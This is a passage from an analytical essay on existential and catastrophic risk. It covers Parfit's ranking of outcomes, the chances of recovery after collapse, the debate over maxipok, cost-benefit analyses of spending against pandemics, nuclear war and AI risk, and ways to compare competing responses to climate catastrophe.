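Parfit rejected the idea that only the average quality of life matters. In his example, a disease makes nearly everyone sterile, and French scientists can produce only enough antidote for France. The French would have had the best lives in the world even without the disease, so the average over all future people is higher if every other nation disappears, even though the French end up slightly worse off. Parfit considered it absurd to call that an improvement, but he admitted that he had not found a theory of how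 future people count that avoided all such conclusions.

Finally, Parfit's ranking assumes that the future is worth having, and it might not be. If the future would contain more suffering than the good in it could make up for, k is negative, and the survival of the last 1 percent would make things worse.

### Would survivors recover?

In the fourteenth century, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of all Europeans and about a tenth of the world's population, according to Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*. European civilisation survived, but this is weak evidence that civilisation would survive a war that killed 99 percent of people everywhere, because no recorded disaster has killed close to that share of humanity.

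In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez makes the most detailed attempt to fill this gap. She considers three catastrophes and asks whether each would lead to extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
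| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage and severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage and a more severe nuclear winter | Fairly unlikely |

Survivors could live for a year or more on leftover food and supplies while they learned to farm, fish or hunt. She estimates that 1 to 2 billion people are already subsistence farmers. She also discusses counterevidence, such as the Franklin expedition, whose well-equipped explorers died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did.

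Rodriguez's main argument is that humanity dies out only if every group of survivors does. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 percent chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is 0.99^800, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000, the chance would be 45 percent, but she finds it implausible that groups so large would each be 99 percent likely to die out.

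The assumption that each group's survival is independent of the others' matters a great deal, because a long nuclear winter could destroy many groups at once. Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000, far fewer than the 80 million who would survive Parfit's war.

Survivors might still fail to recover, however, and Rodriguez leaves permanent stagnation and lasting dystopia for separate work. *Population After a Catastrophe*, a report from the research group CEARCH, is more pessimistic about recovery. It argues that attitudes to family size change slowly, so survivors used to having one or two children would not suddenly want five. If the population fell to 1 billion and people rebuilt quickly, birth rates would soon fall again, and the population would peak well below today's level.

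Growth could be faster in principle. If women had an average of four children who lived to adulthood, the population would grow from 1 billion to 8 billion in three generations. At the growth rates of the years 1000 to 1500, the same growth would take about 2,000 years. The CEARCH report considers such a slow recovery dangerous because it would give people so long to lose knowledge or adopt worse values. It also suggests that a society that reversed its low birth rate might do so through authoritarian government or by restricting women's roles.

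These forecasts extend present trends far into an unfamiliar world. A smaller population is not necessarily worse, and even 2,000 years is a tiny part of a billion. The argument about values is stronger, because bad values could lower k permanently even if the population recovered.

Depleted resources are another obstacle to recovery. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticises longtermists for concentrating on near-term extinction and cites Parfit's comparison as an example. One of its themes is that using up resources makes a given level of technology harder to rebuild. Each collapse could then make recovery from the next one less likely.

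A society that recovers may also have to survive old dangers again. In an exchange with the philosopher William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt discusses catastrophes that strike after people have learned to make superintelligent AI safe. If survivors lost that knowledge, they would have to solve the problem a second time. MacAskill was considering setbacks of at least a century, but Cotton-Barratt thinks even a ten-year setback might be enough to repeat much of the danger.

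### Costs that end and costs that last

People can also recover from a sacrifice made for safety. The model in the first section assumed a permanent sacrifice, but most safety spending is temporary. If humanity has a billion years ahead and each year is equally valuable, a temporary sacrifice gives up a tiny share of the total value.

| Sacrifice | Share of all value | Extinction risk the response must remove |
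|---|---|---|
| Everything of value for 30 years | 0.000003% | 1 in 33 million |
| Half of all value for a century | 0.000005% | 1 in 20 million |
| 5% of value for 10,000 years | 0.00005% | 1 in 2 million |
| 5% of value forever | 5% | 1 in 20 |

On these assumptions, one generation should accept almost any hardship that leaves it able to have descendants, even to remove a very small risk, because only permanent harm could be comparable to losing the whole future. The near-unlimited sacrifice that certainty seemed to justify would then be justified at low probabilities too, which is one reason critics think longtermism is too demanding.

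A catastrophe that leaves survivors can still threaten the long future, because civilisation might never recover. Suppose a response removes a 1 percent chance of such a war, and civilisation would have a 1 percent chance of never recovering from it. The response then saves one part in 10,000 of the future's value, which is more than 3,000 times the value of the next 30 years. If recovery were certain, the long future would not affect the calculation, and removing a 1 percent chance of losing nearly all the value of the next 30 years would be worth at most about 1 percent of that value.

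People faced a choice of this kind during the Cold War. McMahan (1986) discusses an argument against nuclear deterrence with the premise that nuclear war would be worse for future generations than Soviet domination. He defends the assumption that ensuring those generations exist is of the utmost moral importance. Two centuries of domination would take up 0.00002 percent of a billion-year future, but domination that nobody could ever end would be a very different kind of cost.

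It is often hard to predict which kind of cost a response will have. *Beyond Existential Risk*, by MacAskill and Guive Assadi, describes a dictator who secures power for ten years and uses the time to find ways to keep it for another twenty. If artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human-level abilities in all areas, arrives in that period, the dictator could use it to make the regime permanent.

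Even a small chance that an emergency measure becomes permanent can account for most of its expected harm. Suppose a government takes special powers for ten years, with a 10 percent chance that they become permanent and lower the value of the future by 5 percent. The expected loss from permanence is 0.5 percent of that value, and the ten years themselves add little. The measure must therefore reduce extinction risk by at least about half a percentage point to be justified.

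### Surviving in a worse future

MacAskill and Assadi have a general way to compare a safer future with a better one. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if people avoid it. The subscript x stands for an action, and b for a baseline in which people waste the time or money they could have used. If the future after a catastrophe is worth zero, the action's overall impact is

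(Pₓ − P_b)K_b + Pₓ(Kₓ − K_b)

MacAskill and Assadi call the first term "existential impact", because it comes from changing the chance of catastrophe. They call the second "trajectory impact", because it comes from changing how good the future is if no catastrophe happens.

The strong world government described earlier would end a 1 percent risk of extinction from bioweapons but make the future 5 percent worse forever. Its existential impact is 0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, so it fails.

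The verdict depends on the details of the example. The world government would be worth having if the risk were 6 percent, or if a 1 percent risk would otherwise return every century for at least six centuries, assuming nearly all the value comes after those centuries. The case for it would also be overwhelming if its restrictions lasted only a thousand years. But if the bioweapons left survivors with a 90 percent chance of full recovery, the acceptable sacrifice would fall to about 0.1 percent.

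### Are futures either excellent or nearly worthless?

Defenders of maxipok, the rule of maximising the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, can reply that such trade-offs hardly ever arise. Under the Dichotomy assumption, futures are either very good or nearly worthless, whatever people do. If all the good futures are also worth about the same, no policy could make a good future 5 percent worse.

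One reason to believe in Dichotomy is Bostrom's suggestion that many sufficiently good civilisations would converge on the best possible path over time. MacAskill and Assadi reply that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing moral arguments. Another reason is that people may spend more on doing good as they get richer, because their selfish wants are easier to satisfy. But some selfish wants, such as the wish to be the richest person alive, have no collective limit. A society might also have mistaken moral aims and spend its wealth on endless temples to its god.

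Dichotomy might also hold if value has a low upper limit that most surviving civilisations come close to. For example, a peaceful world of a hundred billion happy people already seems to have much of the value that any future could have. But the limit would also have to be far above the value of the present world, or there would be little to gain from a long future. And if value has an upper limit but no lower limit, a tiny chance of suffering across 10^22 star systems could make human survival bad in expectation. A supporter of this view might then have reason to promote extinction, the opposite of what maxipok recommends.

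The most interesting defence is that the best use of resources may be vastly better than nearly all other uses, so that a future without it is almost worthless by comparison. Human experience provides a little evidence for this. In one survey, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But sensations such as brightness and loudness grow much more slowly than the light or sound that causes them. MacAskill and Assadi reasonably remain agnostic, since we can learn little from either finding about what minds in the far future could experience.

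Another of their objections applies even if the best use of resources is a thousand times better than the rest. Different groups may control different parts of space. If 30 percent of resources go to the best use and the rest produce almost nothing of value, the future has about 30 percent of its possible value. Raising that share to 31 percent would increase the future's value by about 3 percent without preventing an existential catastrophe. One reader replied that with a vast number of groups, their differences would average out and the total would be hard to influence. The objection is therefore strongest if a few groups control most resources.

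Their other general objection is based on uncertainty. Someone who gives some credence to Dichotomy and some to a smooth range of futures should usually expect a mixture of the two, which allows for intermediate futures. The exception is if the best futures would be far better if Dichotomy is true. MacAskill and Assadi respond that giving a theory extra weight because it implies more value leads to fanaticism, since an even more extreme theory could always dominate the calculation.

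Maxipok could still be right if smaller changes fade with time and only catastrophes last. MacAskill and Assadi give two reasons to doubt that smaller changes fade. AGI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, because digital agents can copy themselves exactly and check the copies against stored originals. Star systems may also be easy to defend, so whoever settles them first could keep them. They think such permanent arrangements are at least as likely this century as extinction, though they support this by describing mechanisms, not by calculating a probability.

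They conclude that altruists should work on any issue that could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1 percent. Their examples include the rights of digital beings, the ownership of space and the balance of power around AGI. They still consider reducing existential risk important.

Some readers thought the essay's target was too easy. Cotton-Barratt says that calling maxipok false is a "type error", because Bostrom offered it as a rule of thumb, which can be useful even if it sometimes gives the wrong answer. The essay tests a stronger claim, that in the most important decisions any action close to the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. Counterexamples can refute that claim without showing that another rule works better. Cotton-Barratt grants that the essay suggests alternatives, but says it does not argue that pursuing them would be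 better in expectation.

A commenter on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the essay, made the more practical complaint that nobody knows which actions reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might reduce it, but so might continuing it in the hope of making AI safe before someone less careful builds it. This uncertainty is just as much a problem for other attempts to improve the future, since it is at least as hard to predict which institutions will be good for millions of years. Another reader pointed out that rival governments might agree not to end the world but would struggle to agree on which values should shape it.

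Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy. He suspects that most permanent arrangements that lead away from the best futures would leave less than 10 percent of the value otherwise possible, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. On this view, a permanent loss of 5 percent is unusual, and a world government would be more likely to do little lasting harm or to ruin almost everything. If it had a 5 percent chance of destroying 90 percent of the future's value, the expected loss would be 4.5 percent, close to the figure in the original example. But that loss would now count as existential risk, so maxipok would also reject the world government, which would remove a 1 percent risk and create a 5 percent one.

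## How much cost does ordinary cost-benefit analysis justify?

Most responses to catastrophe would cost money for some years without reshaping the whole future, as a world government might. Governments already use cost-benefit analysis to decide how much to spend on reducing a risk of death. It can justify spending very large sums on a danger that is not certain and would not kill everyone, even if only people now alive are counted.

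### The value of a statistical life

Cost-benefit analysis starts from what people pay to avoid small risks. Suppose each of 10,000 people would pay $1,420 to remove a 1-in-10,000 chance of dying this year. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It is not the price of any particular person's life, or what anyone would accept in exchange for certain death.

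Researchers estimate the value of a statistical life by asking people what they would pay to reduce their risk of death, or by observing what they spend on bike helmets and smoke alarms and how much extra they earn for dangerous work. American agencies rely mainly on wages, as Shulman and Thornley explain, while European agencies tend to use surveys. The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) puts the value at $14.2 million for a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012, because prices and incomes have risen.

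An agency considering a safety rule multiplies this value by the number of deaths it expects the rule to prevent, and compares the result with the rule's cost. It discounts later benefits, so at a rate of 7 percent a year, preventing a death in ten years is worth about half as much as preventing one today. Executive orders since the Reagan administration have required American agencies to make these comparisons for major regulations, and courts have struck down rules that gave these comparisons too little weight.

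Cost-benefit analysis can justify very large spending when a small risk threatens everyone. At $14.2 million per life, removing a 1 percent risk of death for 330 million Americans would be worth about $47 trillion, roughly one and a half times what the country produces in a year. A small share of the value people place on their lives can equal a large share of their income, because they value the rest of their lives at far more than they will ever earn.

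### Posner's case

Richard Posner, a federal judge and legal scholar, argued for applying cost-benefit analysis to the largest disasters in his 2004 book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response*. His article *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk* (2006) gives an example. If a tsunami kills 250,000 people once a century, it kills 2,500 a year on average. Sirens, broadcasts and lessons in the warning signs would save many of them at a moderate cost. Moving everyone away from the coast would save more, but in most places it would cost more than it was worth, because people would pay for it every year to avoid a tsunami that comes once a century.

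Posner's book covers asteroids, particle collider accidents, abrupt climate change and bioterrorism. Parson (2007), in *The Big One*, explains its main tool, which Posner calls inverse cost-benefit analysis. Posner divides what society spends each year on avoiding a disaster by the loss the disaster would cause. The result is the yearly probability at which the spending would equal the expected loss. If the real probability is much higher, society is probably spending too little.

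When Posner wrote, the United States spent about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. A strike by an asteroid two kilometres wide might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. The expected loss would be $4 million a year if the yearly chance of a strike were 1 in 750 million. The estimated chance was about 1 in 250,000, which is 3,000 times higher and implies an expected loss of $12 billion a year.

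Posner used similar reasoning about bioterrorism in a talk that Reason reported. He put the cost of a plague that killed 100 million Americans at $1 quadrillion, including $300 trillion for pain and suffering. The government was spending $2 billion a year on research to prevent such a plague. That would equal the expected yearly loss only if the chance of the plague were about 1 in 500,000 per year.

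Parson agrees that asteroids deserved more money but finds several faults in Posner's method. Posner cut the value of a life a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, without a good reason. As a result, he put the cost of an asteroid that killed everyone at only $600 trillion, a fifth of the cost of a smaller one that killed a quarter of humanity.

The method also doesn't account for whether spending would reduce the risk. The right amount to spend is zero if nothing can reduce the risk, however terrible the disaster, and it may be far below the expected loss if a cheap measure would remove the risk entirely.

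The result of a cost-benefit analysis can depend heavily on the estimated chance of disaster. Physicists had considered a remote possibility that a new collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory would start a chain reaction that destroyed the Earth. Posner estimated that the collider's benefits exceeded its ordinary costs by $400 million. He put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million a year, which made the expected loss about $500 million over ten years, so the collider failed the test. It would pass with another team's upper limit of 1 in 500 million, which would reduce the expected loss to only $10 million.

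### A $400 billion programme

Shulman and Thornley avoid part of this problem by starting with particular measures and what they would cost. For the danger itself, they rely mainly on Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years, which are 10 percent for an AI catastrophe, 3 percent for an engineered pandemic and 5 percent for full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one is

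1 − (0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95) ≈ 17 percent

That is about 1.85 percent per decade if the risk is spread evenly. A global catastrophe, as they define it, kills at least 5 billion people, and the world population will stay below 9 billion until 2035. An American's chance of dying in one during the next decade is therefore at least 5/9 of 1.85 percent, or about 1 percent, which is ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

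The largest item in their ten-year programme is a federal biodefence plan, at about $176 billion, which would pay for protective equipment and for prototype vaccines against the virus families most likely to cause pandemics. The next largest is a network that would look for new pathogens in wastewater and waterways, at about $122 billion. They allow up to $10 billion for reducing nuclear risk, partly by taking missiles off hair-trigger alert, and another $10 billion for AI safety and governance. The total is about $320 billion, but they assume a cost of $400 billion to be cautious.

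They assume that the programme would cut the risk of global catastrophe over the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. That lowers each American's risk of death by about 0.055 points and saves 181,500 American lives on average. The benefit is then

181,500 × $7 million ≈ $1.27 trillion

The $7 million is the lowest value of a statistical life that the Department of Transportation used for 2021. Shulman and Thornley also assume that the government pays the full cost at the start and that the benefit arrives only after ten years. Discounting at 7 percent a year reduces the benefit to $646 billion, still well above the cost. About 80 percent of that, or $517 billion, would go to Americans alive today.

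These inputs are deliberately pessimistic. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of 0.5 percentage points is more likely, which makes the benefits more than five times the cost. With the department's main value for 2021, $11.8 million, and a discount rate of 3 percent, the benefits are $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is the effect of the programme. Shulman and Thornley try to make 0.1 percentage points plausible by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that match everything we know about ours, and to consider whether the programme would prevent a catastrophe in one of every thousand. The answer is a judgement, but the case does not need it to be exact. On the pessimistic inputs, the programme breaks even if it prevents a catastrophe in about one world in 1,600, which is a thirtieth of the estimated danger.

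Health economists often value a year of healthy life directly, which gives a less favourable result. At $100,000 a year, the pessimistic benefit falls to $412 billion, barely enough to cover the programme's cost. At $50,000, a figure that analysts often cite but that dates from the 1990s, the benefit would fall short of the cost under the same pessimistic assumptions.

The pandemic measures can also be justified without forecasting an unprecedented disaster. By one estimate, Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century. Cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than the measures would cost.

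### Does concern for the future ask too much?

Shulman and Thornley leave future generations out of these calculations because they think the best-known longtermist argument, which relies on the vast number of future lives, "overshoots" by justifying extreme sacrifices for tiny reductions in existential risk. A government that accepted the argument might pay researchers large salaries to abandon slightly risky technologies. It might also build underground colonies where residents stayed permanently and trained to rebuild civilisation. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions, medical care and parks to pay for these measures.

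They call such a policy democratically unacceptable, meaning that a democratic government could not adopt and keep it because most voters would object. A policy based on cost-benefit analysis has a better chance, since it starts from what citizens are willing to pay for their own safety.

They also argue that the more modest policy would reduce existential risk by almost as much. The best measures against extinction, such as AI safety research and early detection of pathogens, also save enough lives in the near term to pass the ordinary cost-benefit test. The remaining measures are more expensive and less effective, partly because each measure leaves less danger for the next one to remove. They support this with examples rather than measurements, so "almost as much" is an informed guess.

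Refuges are the main exception. A bunker from which a few survivors could rebuild civilisation would save very few people alive today, so it fails a cost-benefit test that counts only their safety. But citizens may also be willing to pay something to protect future generations, and Shulman and Thornley think governments should count that willingness too. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges.

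Ord disagreed about the overshoot in an online reply. He argued that someone can believe people matter equally whenever they live and still think there are limits to what a government may demand of the present generation. Most people who believe that foreigners matter equally do not conclude that their own country should give up nearly everything to help them. Ord added that extinction can seem especially bad for reasons unrelated to huge future populations, such as breaking a chain of 10,000 generations. His proposals are also moderate. He estimates that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its output on existential risks, and suggests at least a hundredfold increase, with perhaps 1 percent as a long-term target.

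One of the paper's two authors answered that the criticism was aimed at the argument from huge future populations. Other longtermist arguments may not overshoot, but they do not establish how much an extra billion dollars of government spending must reduce the risk to be worthwhile.

Ord is right that equal concern for future people does not by itself require unlimited sacrifice. But he draws the limits from other moral and political principles, and he does not derive his 1 percent target from them. Cost-benefit analysis does provide a cut-off, but it is based on what people are willing to pay, which may be less than they should. The two sides also differ widely on the amount. The $400 billion programme would take about 0.13 percent of American output a year, and Ord's target is nearly eight times as large as a share of income.

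### How much to spend on AI risk

Jones reaches much larger figures for AI alone, also without counting future generations. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 percent. Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as they stayed at home and businesses closed. Many experts think AI poses a greater risk of death, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable.

This comparison is only suggestive. Jones points out that the pandemic was short and that nobody knows whether 4 percent was the right amount. Some of the economic loss would also have happened whatever people did, so the full loss overstates what they gave up for safety.

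His second calculation uses the value of a statistical life. At $10 million per life, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, compared with GDP per person of about $85,000. If the danger comes at some point in the next 20 years, people could spread the payment over that time, which would be more than 5 percent of GDP a year. But that is the value of removing the whole risk, and safety spending may remove only some of it.

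The full model takes this into account. People divide their income between consumption and safety for a period of, say, ten years. At the end, AI either kills everyone or does not, and survivors face no further danger from it. The best level of spending satisfies

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × βV

The left side is the value of a little more consumption today. The right side is how much a little more safety spending, x, reduces the risk of extinction, δ, multiplied by the discounted value of the rest of people's lives, βV. If the right side is larger, people should spend more on safety.

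The baseline assumes a 1 percent risk, half of which can be removed. Spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part, leaving a risk of 0.75 percent. The table gives the best level of spending that Jones reports for the baseline and several variations.

| Assumption | Best spending, percent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2 |
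| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| Value of a life is $5 million | 8.3 |
| 20 years until the danger, instead of ten | 10.2 |
| People also care about one future generation | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with inputs drawn at random, including a risk anywhere from zero to 2 percent. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, and it was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of runs. In a third of all runs it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. When he let the risk go as high as 10 percent, the average rose to 20.7 percent of GDP, and the best amount was zero in only 13 percent of runs. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones concluded that the United States should spend at least 1 percent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, and said that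 "you don't have to believe the probability is 90%" to act.

### A problem in the arithmetic

The baseline result is hard to reconcile with its inputs. A year's American GDP is about $31 trillion, and spending all of it would cut the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. In a population of 330 million, that would save 825,000 lives on average, worth $8.25 trillion at $10 million each. The spending would be almost four times the value of the lives saved.

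The discrepancy seems to come from the length of the period. Jones gives an approximate condition for when any spending is worthwhile:

ξ × T × W > 1

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years of spending, and W is the value of removing all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. T should cancel out, because spending the same share of income for ten years instead of one multiplies both the cost and the benefit by ten. In the baseline, ξ is 0.5, T is 10 and W is 0.6. Multiplying all three gives 3, which makes spending look clearly worthwhile, but without T the product is 0.3 and the best amount to spend is zero. The calculation that starts from $100,000 per person avoids this mistake because it divides the payment by the number of years.

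Jones presented the same baseline and condition in August 2025, and the results he gave Gilson in 2026 match them. A large budget can still be justified when all ten years of spending are counted, but only at a higher risk of extinction. With the other baseline inputs unchanged, optimal spending in the model is zero if that risk is below about 2.4 percent. At 5 percent, the lower of the two survey medians that Jones cites, optimal spending is about 8 percent of GDP a year.

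A lower risk can also justify spending if the money reduces risk by more than Jones assumes. On his baseline curve, $400 billion would reduce the risk from AI by only about 0.0045 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect their $400 billion to reduce the total risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. They estimate the cost of a list of neglected projects, many of them cheap, whereas Jones considers what a whole economy could achieve. This difference also explains why they allot AI safety and governance only $10 billion over a decade, while he recommends more than $310 billion a year.

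There is little evidence about which view of effectiveness is closer to the truth. Lashkari observes in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* that it was fairly clear what people were paying for during the pandemic, but much less clear what an investment against AI risk would be. Most proposals for making AI safer would also affect how people develop it, so the cost may include lost benefits from AI as well as money.

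### Where the probabilities come from

Because there are no past cases to count, Shulman and Thornley rely on expert judgement, supported by near misses such as the Cuban Missile Crisis, reports of laboratory leaks, and technological trends. The estimates vary widely. For the annual chance of nuclear war between the United States and Russia, one average of expert forecasts is 0.38 percent, while another researcher's range for a war that grows out of a Cuba-style crisis is 0.02 to 0.5 percent.

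AI is the most speculative case. Lashkari lists biases that could affect the survey of AI researchers, including overconfidence and sensitivity to how questions are worded. He also quotes critics who object that people worried about existential risk paid for the survey and chose its questions. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that small changes in wording had an implausibly large effect on answers to an earlier, similar survey.

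An error in the probabilities matters less for their programme than for Jones's model. If the danger were only a tenth of their estimate, or 0.185 percent per decade, the programme would still pay for itself on the pessimistic inputs if it removed a third of that danger. That target is demanding but not absurd for measures aimed directly at the main threats, and the pandemic measures have a separate justification. In Jones's model, raising the risk from 1 percent to 5 percent can raise the justified spending from nothing to trillions of dollars.

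### From small risks to the death of everyone

Both calculations assume that everyone dying would be as bad as the sum of the individual deaths. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, doubts that societies act as if they believed this. She uses asteroids as a test because they too could kill everyone and because deflecting one protects people in every country.

American spending on asteroids has grown since Posner wrote, and in 2022 NASA changed the path of a harmless one. Chevalier estimates that about $3 billion of spending has halved the chance that an asteroid will devastate the United States, a reduction of 1.2 in 100,000 over ten years. That saves about 4,000 American lives on average, at roughly $0.75 million each. If the budget reflects what Americans think such protection is worth, they value a life at a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones uses for people ten years from now.

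They may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. They do not seem indifferent, since 60 percent of Americans in a 2023 survey made asteroid defence a top priority for NASA. Politicians also have little reason to spend money on a disaster that will probably not happen while they are in office, and each country can hope that another will pay. Chevalier's figure is therefore better evidence of what governments will do than of what protection is worth.

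There are also reasons to raise the value. The American and British governments have considered a higher value for deaths from cancer than for deaths in accidents, because cancer is usually a worse way to die. Shulman and Thornley suggest that the same applies to starving in a nuclear winter. And anyone who agrees with Parfit that the end of humanity would be far worse than the deaths of nearly everyone will think that adding up the value of individual lives gives too low a total.

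### The limit of what people can pay

The value per life used for small risks cannot apply unchanged to large ones. At $10 million per life, removing a 50 percent risk of death would be worth $5 million to each person. That is nearly 60 years of average GDP per head, more than almost anyone could pay. Parson notes that in standard models the value per unit of risk is constant only for risks below about 1 in 1,000, because paying to remove larger risks leaves people noticeably poorer.

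Shulman and Thornley's programme is within this range, since it would change each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800. The 1 percent risk in Jones's example is ten times the limit. His model accounts for this by assuming, as Weitzman did, that extra consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are.

The limit on spending is stricter for the world than for one country. A government can borrow abroad to pay for a large programme, but humanity has nobody to borrow from and must take the workers and materials from other uses. Multiplying the lives at stake by a dollar value per life is therefore a poor guide when extinction is likely, because it gives a sum larger than the economy. The practical question is how much people can give up and still live decently.

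### What passes and what fails

The results vary more with the price and effect of the response than with the size of the disaster.

| Response | Does it pass? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Tsunami warnings | Yes | They save many lives at a moderate cost |
| Moving people away from coasts | Usually not | The yearly cost exceeds the yearly expected loss |
| Shulman and Thornley's $400 billion programme | Yes, if it cuts risk by about 0.06 points or more | Benefits of $646 billion on pessimistic inputs |
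| A $1 trillion programme that cuts risk by 0.1 points | Not for the United States alone | Several countries could share the cost, and all would benefit |
| Refuges | Only if citizens will pay for the sake of future people | They save few people now alive |
| Isolated underground colonies | No | Extreme cost to people now alive |
| Spending 15.8% of GDP a year on AI safety | Not on Jones's baseline inputs | It costs more than the lives it saves are worth |

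Cost-benefit analysis is least reliable for responses whose main harm is not financial. Economists can observe how much extra pay people want for dangerous work, but there is no market in which whole populations sell their privacy or their right to vote. An agency could survey people about what these are worth, but the answers would mean little if the loss might be permanent and would fall mostly on people not yet born. Very cautious regulation is similarly hard to assess, because people who would have benefited from a delayed medicine may never know that the delay harmed them.

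## How do competing dangers and competing solutions change the answer?

A programme can be worth much more than it costs and still be the wrong choice, because another might achieve nearly as much for less. Programmes against different catastrophes also compete, since people can only give up so much in total.

### Choosing between two solutions

Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent. Solution A costs 1 and cuts the risk to 4 percent. Solution B costs 5 and cuts it to 2 percent, and both together cut it to 1 percent. The net gain is the fall in expected loss minus the cost. If the catastrophe would cost 100, the net gain from A is 0.06 × 100 − 1, or 5.

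| Choice | Cost | Remaining risk | Net gain if the catastrophe costs 100 | Net gain if it costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| A | 1 | 4% | 5 | 59 |
| B | 5 | 2% | 3 | 75 |
| Both | 6 | 1% | 3 | 84 |

If the catastrophe costs 100, B is better than doing nothing but worse than A, so anyone who compared B only with inaction would choose the wrong solution. If it costs 1,000, people should do both A and B.

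On its own, B removes 8 percentage points of risk for 5 units. For people who already have A, adding B removes only 3 more points for the same 5 units, which is worthwhile only if the loss from the catastrophe exceeds about 167. Unless the budget is tight, B alone is never the best choice, because any loss big enough to make B better than A is also big enough to justify adding A. With only 5 units to spend and a loss of 1,000, B is the best choice.

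The larger the loss, the less the costs matter. Suppose a third solution costs 80 and would cut the remaining risk from 1 percent to 0.9 percent. If the catastrophe would cause a loss of 1,000, this solution would be a waste of money, because it would reduce the expected loss by only 1. If the loss is unlimited, cost no longer matters, and people should buy this solution and any other that reduces the risk at all.

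### Three responses to a climate catastrophe

Real solutions differ in more than cost and effect. *Responding to Threats of Climate Change Mega-Catastrophes* (Kousky, Rostapshova and colleagues, 2010) compares three ways to prevent or limit a global and largely irreversible climate disaster. Such a disaster could be the collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet, which could raise sea levels by up to five metres over several centuries, or a series of droughts and food shortages that led to mass migration and war.

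The responses are drastic cuts in greenhouse gas emissions, geoengineering and large-scale adaptation. Geoengineering means deliberately altering the climate, for example by spreading sulphate particles in the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight. Adaptation includes moving people away from coasts and stockpiling food. The four criteria for comparing them are efficacy, cost, robustness and flexibility. Robustness is how well a response works if the danger differs from what people expected, and flexibility is how easily people can expand the response, reduce it or change course.

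| | Drastic emissions cuts | Geoengineering with particles | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | Probably high, but lower against a chain of regional disasters | High if researchers can make it safe and reliable | Varies, but gradual relocation would probably work |
| Cost | Potentially very high | Modest direct cost, but possibly large side effects | Low for emergency plans, high for relocation |
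| Robustness | High | High if used well | Low for sea walls, higher for relocation and emergency plans |
| Flexibility | Low | Easy to adjust, but dangerous to stop | High for emergency stockpiles, limited for most other measures |

Geoengineering would have a far lower direct cost than strict emissions cuts. Kousky and colleagues cite an estimate of $25 billion to $50 billion a year for the particles, whereas strict cuts might make world output in 2050 as much as 5.5 percent lower than it would otherwise be. But the particles would not remove any greenhouse gases, so if people stopped spreading them, the warming they had masked would return abruptly.

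The paper recommends starting with some investment in all three responses, mostly in research and cheap preparations, without fully committing to any. This is partly because each extra dollar spent on the same response tends to buy less safety, and partly because any response might fail. The responses also suit different circumstances. Geoengineering may not be worth its risks if climate change turns out to be moderate, but it might be the only response fast enough if a catastrophe is close.

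The case for spreading the money is weaker if the responses are likely to fail together. Suppose two measures each have a 50 percent chance of failing, and either would prevent a disaster if it worked. With both in place, the chance of disaster is 25 percent if their failures are independent, but 50 percent if they always fail together. All three climate responses need international cooperation, so a breakdown in relations between the major powers could undermine them all.

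### When several catastrophes threaten at once

Martin and Pindyck address competition between threats, whereas Kousky and colleagues do not ask how much to spend on climate change compared with other threats. Martin and Pindyck measure the benefit of averting a catastrophe by the share of consumption society would be willing to pay to avert it.

In a two-date example, society would give up a third of its consumption to avert a catastrophe that is certain to halve consumption at the later date. If a second catastrophe is certain to halve it again at that date, society would give up 40 percent to avert just one of them, even though the other would still happen.

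The added catastrophe changes the value of averting the original one in two opposite ways. It lowers that value by leaving less consumption for the original catastrophe to destroy. But it also raises it by making people poorer, so that each unit of consumption matters more to them. The balance depends on η, which measures the strength of this second effect. Economists also call η relative risk aversion, because people with a higher η are less willing to gamble with their consumption.

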